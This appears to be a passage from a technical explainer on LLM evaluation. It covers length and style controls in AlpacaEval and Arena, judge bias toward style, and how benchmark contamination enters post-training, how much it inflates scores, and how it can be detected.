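Dubois and colleagues estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x* is

$$\mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}_m-\mathrm{len}_b}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}_m-\mathrm{len}_b)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

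The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term, θ, is the general strength of each model. The middle term is the effect of length, and its tanh function makes extra length count for less as the gap grows. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, a gap of two gives 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others.

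The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero. The Mistral model's win rate falls to 30.0%, and that of Claude 3 Opus rises to 40.4%. Open-weight models trained with RLHF dropped the most places in the ranking. This is consistent with the idea that they had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers, but it doesn't prove it.

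The researchers also tested how easily a developer could change the score by asking a model for shorter or longer answers.

| Model and type of win rate | Concise answers | Normal answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
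| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Across the models tested, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 25% to 10% of their average. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers. That gain may reflect a real difference in quality, because a model told to be as concise as possible may leave out something useful.

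Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07). GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers may have been distorting its agreement with people. The corrected score doesn't necessarily measure content alone, because Arena's ratings had no style correction at the time and its voters also like long answers.

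A developer can still manipulate the corrected score. In one attack, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the strongest at full length. Length then closely tracked winning, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a much better result at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced it to 12.2%, still three times the raw score. Anyone who read the answers would notice the trick, but ordinary training can also shift the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to obey length limits and moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the target length.

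### Arena's style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a similar correction for human votes. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. The probability that A beats B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\mathrm{logistic}\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

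Each β is a model's strength after the adjustment, each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The difference in length, for example, is

$$z_1=\mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{\mathrm{length}_A-\mathrm{length}_B}{\mathrm{length}_A+\mathrm{length}_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A reader would barely notice a 20-token gap between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, which gives a difference of 20/1,020, or 0.02. The same gap between answers of 20 and 40 tokens gives 20/60, or 0.33. Normalizing then puts the four features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared.

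Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

Suppose a verbose model beats a terse one in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 Arena points. The two format their answers identically, but the verbose model's answers are usually longer by one unit of *z*, which is one standard deviation if LMSYS normalized the features in the usual way. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a lead of 27 points.

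| Verbose model's answer, compared with the terse model's | Expected win rate | Lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| One unit shorter | 48% | −16 |
| Same length | 54% | 27 |
| One unit longer (its usual answer) | 60% | 70 |
| Two units longer | 66% | 114 |

The adjusted rating uses the second row. The verbose model stays ahead but loses more than half of its lead. The calculation estimates the effect of length from battles between many other models, and assumes that length helps this model as much as the others.

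Style control changed Arena's ranking noticeably in August 2024. Ranks here allow for ties, as explained in the section on Arena.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

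After adjusting for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th on hard prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Small models with an appealing style fell the most, which helps explain why many users had thought GPT-4o-mini overrated and Claude underrated. The top model remained first, so style didn't account for all of the differences in ranking.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the style controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled tone on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which had a notably cheerful style, fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji had almost no effect of their own, with a coefficient of −0.004. The coefficients for very positive and negative answers were 0.029 and −0.043, much smaller in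 size than the 0.238 for length.

Unadjusted win rates make tone look much more important. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones at the same rate. Some of this is probably because cheerful models also write longer answers or are better in other ways. When LMArena removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042. But if the features are standardized, a rare tone can have a small coefficient and still matter a lot in the votes where it appears.

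Oddly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's own examples suggest that accuracy may be the reason. The "negative" answer lectures a user about the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, giving a girl seven sisters instead of one. The "very negative" answer curtly but correctly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters could prefer the second kind of answer without caring about tone. Two examples can't establish the cause, but they show how easily a style label can pick up differences in content.

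### What the default ranking controls for in 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, according to its announcement of the Arena Leaderboard Dataset. The style-controlled version is almost certainly the default for text. In August 2025, Arena announced in its changelog that the search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style had different effects on search answers. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if ordinary Bradley–Terry were already the default. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference also labeled the style-controlled text ranking the "default view" in October 2026.

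The default seems to adjust for length and formatting but not for tone. The May 2026 corrections for answer position and shared company, described earlier, also apply to the text ranking. LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but the changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 records no such change. The vote data that LMArena (2025) released in July 2025 includes token and Markdown counts for style control, with no mention of emoji or tone. A model therefore probably keeps any votes it wins by being warm or flattering.

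Voters' tastes haven't obviously changed. The length coefficient was nearly the same in August 2024 and April 2025, and LMArena found that its style coefficients were fairly stable from April to July 2025.

### When the correction removes real quality

These regressions are observational because they use whatever lengths and styles the models produced. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. A regression that includes length but not the quality of the explanation will attribute votes to length that were due to the explanation.

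A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose voters don't care about length at all, only about whether an answer explains its reasoning. An answer that does so beats one that doesn't 75% of the time, and otherwise the two models are even. Model A explains its reasoning in 80% of its answers and model B in 40%, independently. A is then the only one to explain in 48% of battles, and B is the only one in 8%. A's win rate is

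$$0.48\times0.75+0.08\times0.25+0.44\times0.50=0.60$$

Now suppose that only explanations make answers longer. The lengths then match only when both models explain or neither does, and A wins 50% of those battles. Style control therefore removes A's entire lead, even though voters preferred A for something useful.

If the extra text were padding that voters mistook for effort, removing the lead would be right, but the lengths and votes could be exactly the same. An evaluator therefore can't tell the two cases apart from lengths and votes alone, even with more votes.

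One partial remedy is to measure content separately from length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) includes both length and the share of each answer's content that the other answer lacks, so that new material doesn't have to count only as length. But a similarity score doesn't measure whether the new material is relevant or true.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows both the value of style control and this danger. Showdown is a public leaderboard based on votes that users of Scale's chat application cast during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The two don't add up to 100% partly because users can call a tie.) When the ranking was adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from 1st to 4th, while GPT-5 Chat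 rose from a tie for 2nd to 1st.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text because Scale hadn't asked them for formatting, and users rated them lower for it. Controlling for Markdown corrected for this and moved o3 from 9th to 5th. A developer can usually fix missing formatting with an instruction, so its absence is weak evidence about o3's abilities.

Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggests that they may have associated the wait with deeper thought. But reasoning before answering also takes time, and Scale found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. If reasoning improves the answers, controlling for loading time can remove some of that improvement from the score. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, while applying all the controls together moved it only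 to 3rd. Scale acknowledges that factors it didn't measure could explain the correlations between style and votes.

### Rewriting the same answer

An experiment can separate style from content by changing only the style. Researchers would rewrite an answer in a different style, such as a longer one, check that its claims and explanations are unchanged, and randomly choose which version each voter sees. If voters preferred the longer version, style would be the reason.

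Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of people. They took a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts and applied four kinds of changes, one at a time, to the whole set. GPT-4o-mini also made the style changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim, and the researchers introduced the errors. The last column applies each loss to a model that had been winning half its comparisons.

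| Change to every answer | Loss of score | A 50% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 46% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 2% |

A bad tone lowered the judge's scores about seven times as much as a factual error. This is stronger evidence than a regression because the original answers were the same in every row. It doesn't show that the judge gave errors little weight, because it may have failed to detect them. Compression could also have removed explanations that made the facts easier to follow. The best judges of 2026 are much better at recognizing correct answers, so they would probably penalize the errors more.

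Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate answers on style, correctness and other qualities, as well as overall. Models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers conclude that judges implicitly favor style, but this finding is weaker than it looks because the same judge gave both scores. A good overall impression may have raised the style score, rather than good style raising the overall score. The section on human judgments describes a similar effect in crowdworkers' ratings.

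Other researchers have used rewriting to study or train reward models. RM-Bench, described earlier, compares right and wrong answers in three styles. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve one attribute of an answer while preserving everything else, and trains on the result. *RewardExplainer* (2026) shows that such edits need care. With a simple prompt, a language model's rewrites averaged 9.38 out of 10 when it was asked to add a feature to an answer and 7.97 when it was asked to remove one, as rated by GPT-5-mini. A more guided method scored over 9 for both. A language model's rating isn't enough to confirm that a rewrite kept the original content, so a trial with human voters should have people check the rewrites too.

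Such a trial needn't be large. If one unit of extra length has the effect that Arena's coefficient implies, the longer of two versions of an answer should win about 56% of votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect that effect easily. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but LMArena's 2025 work on tone was still observational.

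### Is style a distortion or part of quality?

There is a good case for leaving style in the score, because users never see an answer's content without its style. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and someone nervous about giving a presentation may need some encouragement. LMArena treats tone, formatting and emotional resonance as components of preference, alongside helpfulness.

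The argument for removing style from a preference score is that style is easy to change. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 64% without giving the model any more knowledge or skill. Even if voters are right to prefer somewhat longer answers today, rewarding length encourages developers to keep making answers longer. Style can also hide faults, as when assertive wording made human raters miss errors.

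Which score to use depends on how the model will be used. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes should look at the unadjusted rating too, since the chatbot's style is part of what they will get. A company that will set its own format and length should give more weight to the style-controlled rating. Neither rating measures content alone, and a model that leads on both is a safer choice than one that leads on only one.

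A developer can also test directly whether a new version is better or only wordier. Suppose it beats the old version 58% of the time. The developer can prompt the old version to match the new one's length, format and tone, then repeat the comparison. If the new version's win rate drops to 51%, a prompt could have produced most of the gain without any training. If it stays near 58%, and readers find that the old version filled the extra space with repetition, the new version's answers contained more substance.

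## How do test questions get into post-training, and how much do they inflate scores?

A model's writing style, such as a warm tone, doesn't raise its score on a fixed test with an answer key, but remembering the questions can. Benchmark contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data.

Contamination is common and often accidental. In the best controlled experiment so far, leaking half the questions from six tests into fine-tuning raised the average score by 7 to 9 points. Outsiders can rarely prove that a leak happened, and reinforcement learning makes leaks harder to detect.

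### Where the leaks come from

The broadest source is web text. People post benchmark questions online, often with worked solutions, and these end up in a base model's training data. This happens before post-training, but the finished chat model retains whatever the base model memorized. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of base-model training, so the developers focused on removing test questions from the data used at that stage. Their first attempt missed questions from the reading test SQuAD because of a processing error, and also mishandled DROP, whose short questions each refer to a passage.

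Public fine-tuning datasets bring in test questions more directly. Developers often assemble them from older datasets, which can include tests. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a popular preference dataset, searched it for 13-word sequences shared with three sets of test prompts and removed 48 examples. The paper advised users to check for overlap with any other test. Anyone who skipped that check would have trained on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

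A language model that has seen a test may reproduce some of the questions when a developer asks it for training examples, so synthetic data can pass a leak from one model to another. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), whose reward models once led RewardBench, may be an example. RewardBench's maintainers told the developers that about 5,000 of their training prompts, which came from the synthetic dataset Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. The model behind Magpie Ultra may have seen RewardBench, or both datasets may have drawn on the same older prompts. Surprisingly, the reward models improved after the developers removed the overlap. The training data may have paired the shared prompts with different answers, which would give little help on the test.

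In reinforcement learning, a leak can be just a question and its final answer. Developers now often train on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a test question is among these problems, the model writes its own solutions and training reinforces the ones that reach the official answer.

MATH and GSM8K each come with thousands of official training questions, and training on these isn't contamination. Lambert considers it rational for a lab to do so if the lab doesn't track those tests. But a model trained on MATH's training questions has an advantage on MATH over one that wasn't, even if neither was trained on the test questions.

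### Matching word sequences

Decontamination means searching the training data for test questions and removing the matches. Most tools look for n-grams, which are sequences of consecutive words, that appear in both texts.

*Tulu 3* (2024) checks for overlap between test questions and training prompts by looking for shared sequences of eight tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token sequence that also appears in the training prompt. If one training prompt matches more than half of the question's tokens, the question counts as overlapping. The check compares only prompts because developers often replace the answers in a dataset with new ones.

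Suppose a test includes this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in total?" The table applies the rule to two possible training prompts, counting whole words for simplicity.

| Training prompt | Matched words of the test question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with 15 loaves instead of 12 | 19 of 23 | Removed |
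| "In the afternoon a bakery sold double the 12 loaves it had sold that morning. What was the day's total?" | 0 of 23 | Kept |

The paraphrase goes undetected because it never shares more than three consecutive words with the original. It is also the worse leak of the two because its answer is still 36, while a model can learn only the method from the prompt with the changed number, which has a different answer.

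Embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so a question and its paraphrase should have similar embeddings. The Tülu 3 team tried comparing embeddings but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic, so they went back to matching word sequences.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia combined the two methods and added a language model to settle doubtful cases. The developers used both shared word sequences and embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the pairs that were similar enough on either measure, and the developers removed the examples it rated as sufficiently serious leaks. This should catch many more paraphrases, though it depends on the judge's accuracy and on the search finding the paraphrase in the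 first place.

Plain matching still finds leaks in newer training data. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) flagged 16 questions from MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and 96 from OlympiadBench as highly likely overlaps. It found none from five other tests, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

### Overlaps in popular datasets

The Tülu 3 team found overlaps in many datasets that other developers were using. These are some of the larger ones:

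| Training dataset | Test | Share of test questions that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evol-CodeAlpaca | HumanEval (programming) | 70.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |
| DaringAnteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HumanEval | 17.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now (safety) | 39.7% |

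They also removed the TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback but gave no overlap rate for that pair.

ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M are datasets of real conversations with chatbots. The developers warn that such datasets are likely to contain test questions, probably because people paste them in to see how a chatbot does. Training on these conversations can therefore contaminate a test even if the people who collected them had never heard of it.

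Leaked questions can make up much of a test but very little of the training data. The developers removed only 1.1% of WildGuardMix to eliminate its overlaps with their safety tests, including the 39.7% overlap in the table. Someone reading a few hundred random training examples could easily miss a leak of that size.

The overlap rate also isn't the amount of inflation. Suppose a share *s* of the questions leaked. If the model would answer a share *a* of them correctly without the leak and a share *m* with it, then

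$$\text{inflation} = s\,(m-a)$$

If 18.2% of the test questions leaked into training and a model now answers 90% of those correctly, its score rises by 7.3 points if it would otherwise have got 50% right. The gain is only 1.8 points if it would otherwise have got 80% right. If training left no usable memory of the questions, the model answers them no more accurately than it would have without the leak, and the inflation is zero.

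Overlap rates give *s* but not *m*. Tülu 3 reports small drops in performance after several rounds of decontamination, but this is weak evidence of inflation because the removed examples may also have taught the model something useful. Measuring the inflation properly requires deliberately adding test questions to the training data.

### A deliberate leak

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked a randomly chosen half of the questions from each of six tests: OlympiadBench, GPQA Diamond, Minerva Math, AMC 2023, and the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. They leaked 622 questions in all.

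Their clean fine-tuning set for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 10,000 examples. The contaminated set added three copies of each leaked question with a solution written by QwQ-32B, a stronger model. Over five passes through the data, Qwen trained on each leaked question 15 times. The researchers then trained some models with reinforcement learning, again with or without the leaked questions. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 30,000 clean examples and nine copies of each leaked question.

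| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning data | Qwen average | Llama average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Leaked | None | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Clean | Leaked | 39.7 | 37.6 |
| Leaked | Clean | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| Leaked | Leaked | 45.0 | 39.0 |

Contaminated fine-tuning raised Qwen's average by 8.8 points and Llama's by 7.4. Qwen's score rose on all six tests, with the largest gain on AMC 2023 (11.7 points) and the smallest on Minerva Math (6.5). Many of the leaked Minerva solutions were wrong, because QwQ-32B had solved only 57% of the questions even with up to 64 attempts at each, and this may be why the gain there was smallest.

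Leaking the questions only in reinforcement learning had no clear effect. Qwen's average was 0.8 points lower than with clean reinforcement learning, and Llama's was 2.2 points higher. Three of the six tests have 40 questions or fewer, so these differences could easily be noise. The reinforcement learning was also short, at one pass over about 4,100 clean problems and two copies of each leaked question. A longer run on leaked questions might have a larger effect.

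Most of the inflation remained after later clean training. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points remained for Qwen, but they compare a model that had reinforcement learning with one that didn't. It is fairer to compare the two Qwen models that had clean reinforcement learning, which scored 45.6 and 40.5. By that measure, about 5 of the original 8.8 points remained for Qwen and about 6 of 7.4 for Llama.

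Some of the gain may be real learning, since the leaked examples included full solutions to competition problems, and training on these may improve a model's performance on similar problems it hasn't seen. A useful control would add the same number of solved problems from other contests instead. Without that control, the 8.8 points can only be read as the total benefit of training on the leaked questions, which may include more than memorization.

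### What detectors look for

Training on a text makes the model more likely to produce that text, and most contamination detectors look for traces of this. A simple one has the model answer a question *q* and calculates the average log probability of its answer *o*:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|o|}\log \pi(o\mid q)$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens and π the model. An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, while one whose tokens have a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22. The detector treats the higher score as a sign that the model has seen the question. The obvious difficulty is that a model is also confident about easy questions.

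Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on the leaked and unleaked halves. They measured how often a detector gives a random leaked question a higher score than a random unleaked one, so guessing would give 50%. On the contaminated Qwen model, the simple detector above did this 75.5% of the time. The best detector, which also uses a reference model trained on similar data, did it 89.1% of the time.

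After clean reinforcement learning, these figures fell to 61.3% and 80.1%. In a longer run of 156 training steps, the detectors that don't use a reference model fell to about 50%. The model's scores stayed high, so it had kept what it learned from the leak. But reinforcement learning had also made it more confident on the unleaked questions, which closed the gap that the detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a standard feature of such algorithms that limits how much each update can change the model. Developers use this limit to keep training stable, so they can weaken the evidence of a leak without intending to.

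The detectors did even worse on models that had already learned to reason at length. Training on leaked questions raised the average scores of four such models by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but almost all the detectors performed close to chance. The models also became more confident on similar questions they had never seen, which suggests that they learned general methods from the leaked solutions in addition to memorizing the answers.

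This setting favored the detectors because the researchers knew which half was clean, while an outsider usually has no clean half for comparison. A detector's failure to find contamination is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release intermediate versions of their models so outsiders can test them before later training hides the evidence.

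### Detecting leaks in reinforcement learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, introduced Self-Critique, a method to detect test questions that leaked into the reinforcement learning stage. This training tends to make a model settle on one rewarded way of solving a problem. Self-Critique has the model solve a question, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. If the second solution follows nearly the same path as the first, Self-Critique treats that as a sign of contamination.

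The comparison uses the model's uncertainty at each token, called entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where *p_t*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at step *t*. Entropy is 0.69 when the model is evenly split between two tokens and 0.06 when it gives one of them a 99% chance. The score is the cosine similarity of the two solutions' entropy sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. Solutions of 400 and 500 tokens with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

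Tao and colleagues leaked half the questions from each of two AIME contests and used two sets of synthetic logic puzzles that no model could have seen. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique ranked a leaked question above a clean one 70% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the best earlier detector. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the figures were 64% and 54%.

That is a real improvement on detectors that mostly performed near chance, but 70% isn't enough to accuse a developer of training on any single question. The AIME results are also very uncertain, because each compares 15 leaked questions with 15 clean ones. Self-Critique scored 72% on each AIME contest with Qwen, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of each score at about 9 points. On one set of puzzles, SAT, another method by the same researchers did better than Self-Critique with Qwen (77% against 67%).

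Self-Critique also works less well when the test has already leaked into the base model's web text. On GSM8K, Tao and colleagues found that its accuracy improved considerably when they compared only questions with weaker signs of an earlier leak. This matters because popular tests are the most likely to have leaked both before and during post-training. The method also needs the probabilities of at least the few most likely tokens at each step, which not every company provides.

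Combining evidence from many questions can give a firmer answer about whether a test as a whole is contaminated. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) introduces a detector that removes a model's reasoning and measures how often it still answers correctly. The paper tests the detector on 700 MATH training questions with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers disclosed that they trained on this material. The model got 22.1% right, compared with a reference score of 17.0%, and the detector gave 99% confidence of contamination. It gave 88% confidence for an older OLMo model.

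### Why did random rewards improve Qwen's math?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models improved on standard math tests even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. Random rewards contain no information about math, so the source of the improvement was unclear.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got worse. They attribute the difference to contamination of Qwen's base model.

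The paper's best evidence for a leak comes from a test that gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked how often the model completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

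Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions. It could hardly have solved these, since the missing part often contained necessary information. Qwen reproduced nothing from the two tests published after its release. In a similar check, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen's advantage over Llama largely disappeared on SimpleQA, a test of general facts, so Qwen isn't just better at completing any question.

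It is harder to show that this leak caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the training algorithm's limits on updates. In their example, the algorithm resists changes of more than 20% in a token's probability. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and random pushes in both directions roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token tends to become more likely.

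Random rewards can therefore make a model's likely outputs even more likely. This helps if the model's most likely answer is correct, whether the model memorized that answer or has a reliable method for finding it. The mechanism fits both contamination and the rival explanation that training brings out skills the model already has. Shao and colleagues favored a version of the rival explanation, pointing to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing code.

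To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable. They conclude that memory, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500.

This conclusion is too strong. The new problems were long chains of arithmetic with decimal answers, so they differed from MATH-500 in much more than leakage. The researchers report that Qwen gave its tokens much lower probabilities on the ten-step problems, typically around 50%. Under their mechanism, random rewards should do little on those problems even if the gains on MATH-500 came entirely from skill.

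Other results from the same paper also fit the rival explanation. The Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the researchers put questions in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen back to the score it could already get without that format. That part of the gain came from better use of existing abilities, though some of those abilities may be memorization.

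*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues for the rival explanation, that surprising effects like those of random rewards depend on a model's existing abilities. The researchers compared tasks by signs of contamination and by how well they suited those abilities. On two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, neither Qwen nor Llama showed signs of contamination, but both were well suited to the task. The researchers report that contamination wasn't necessary for the effects and that existing ability predicted them better.

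*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved substantially when trained on incorrect rewards, while the scores of Llama and OLMo models stayed low. The paper interprets this as training activating memorized answers, though it found weaker signs of this in Qwen3-8B than in the older Qwen model.

Lambert, one of Shao's coauthors, says in a lecture that the gains are "only explicable with contamination in the base model". He is more careful in his textbook, where he notes that nobody can prove exactly why these models behave as they do. The textbook's position seems right. Qwen2.5 almost certainly saw much of MATH-500 with its answers, and this probably contributed to the gains, but the KOR-Bench results suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

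A better experiment would leak a random half of a new math test into a base model's training data, then train the model with random rewards and compare its scores on the two halves. The gains would come from memory if only the leaked half improved, and from skill if both halves improved equally. Until someone does this, researchers shouldn't judge a new training method by Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 alone.

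### When a leak changes the ranking

Many people read benchmark scores mainly to learn which model is better, and a leak that affects both models equally may not change the ranking. Suppose model A would get 55% on a test and model B 50%, and that 18.2% of the questions leak into both models' training data. If each model then answers 90% of the leaked questions correctly, A scores 61.4% and B 57.3%, so A still leads, by about 4 points instead of 5. If the questions leak only to B, B leads by 57.3% to 55%.

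The models trained by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern:

| Leak in fine-tuning | Qwen average | Llama average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 38.4 | 33.3 | Qwen, by 5.1 |
| Both models | 47.2 | 40.7 | Qwen, by 6.5 |
| Only Llama | 38.4 | 40.7 | Llama, by 2.3 |

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Llama had more clean examples and more copies of each leaked question. But it shows that a leak of realistic size can outweigh a 5-point difference between models.

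Training two models on the same leaked questions can reverse their ranking if one gains more than the other. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues contaminated this way included DeepSeek-trained versions of Qwen and Llama. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version led by 54.4 to 48.4 before the contamination, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama version led by 60.1 to 57.1 afterward.

Developers who compare two versions of their own model are in a better position, because both versions inherit the same leaked test questions from the base model. They can limit the remaining risk by checking the data that only one version used. But the random-reward experiments suggest that one training method may draw out memorized answers more than another, even when neither adds new test questions.

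## How can tuned models be compared when a benchmark may have leaked?

One model can be better prepared for a test than another even if neither has seen any of the test questions. For example, only one may have trained on MATH's official training questions. Training on other tests with the same format can also raise a score, and a search for leaked questions won't detect this training.

Unequal training on the task and leaked questions need different remedies. Giving every model the same task training before the test removes most of the advantage of extra training, but it doesn't erase memorized answers. New questions make memorized answers useless, though models with more task training still have an advantage. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, which would lower the score of even a model that never saw the leaked questions.

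### Equal practice before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice matters. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around that time, developers began to report mixing instructions and question-answering data into base-model training. Models trained with more computation score higher, so the researchers controlled for it by fitting

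$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* the computation used in training, *c_e* the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and retested the models. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. They repeated the experiment with 36 chat models.

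| Models and test | Newer models' lead | Gap after equal practice, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Base models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
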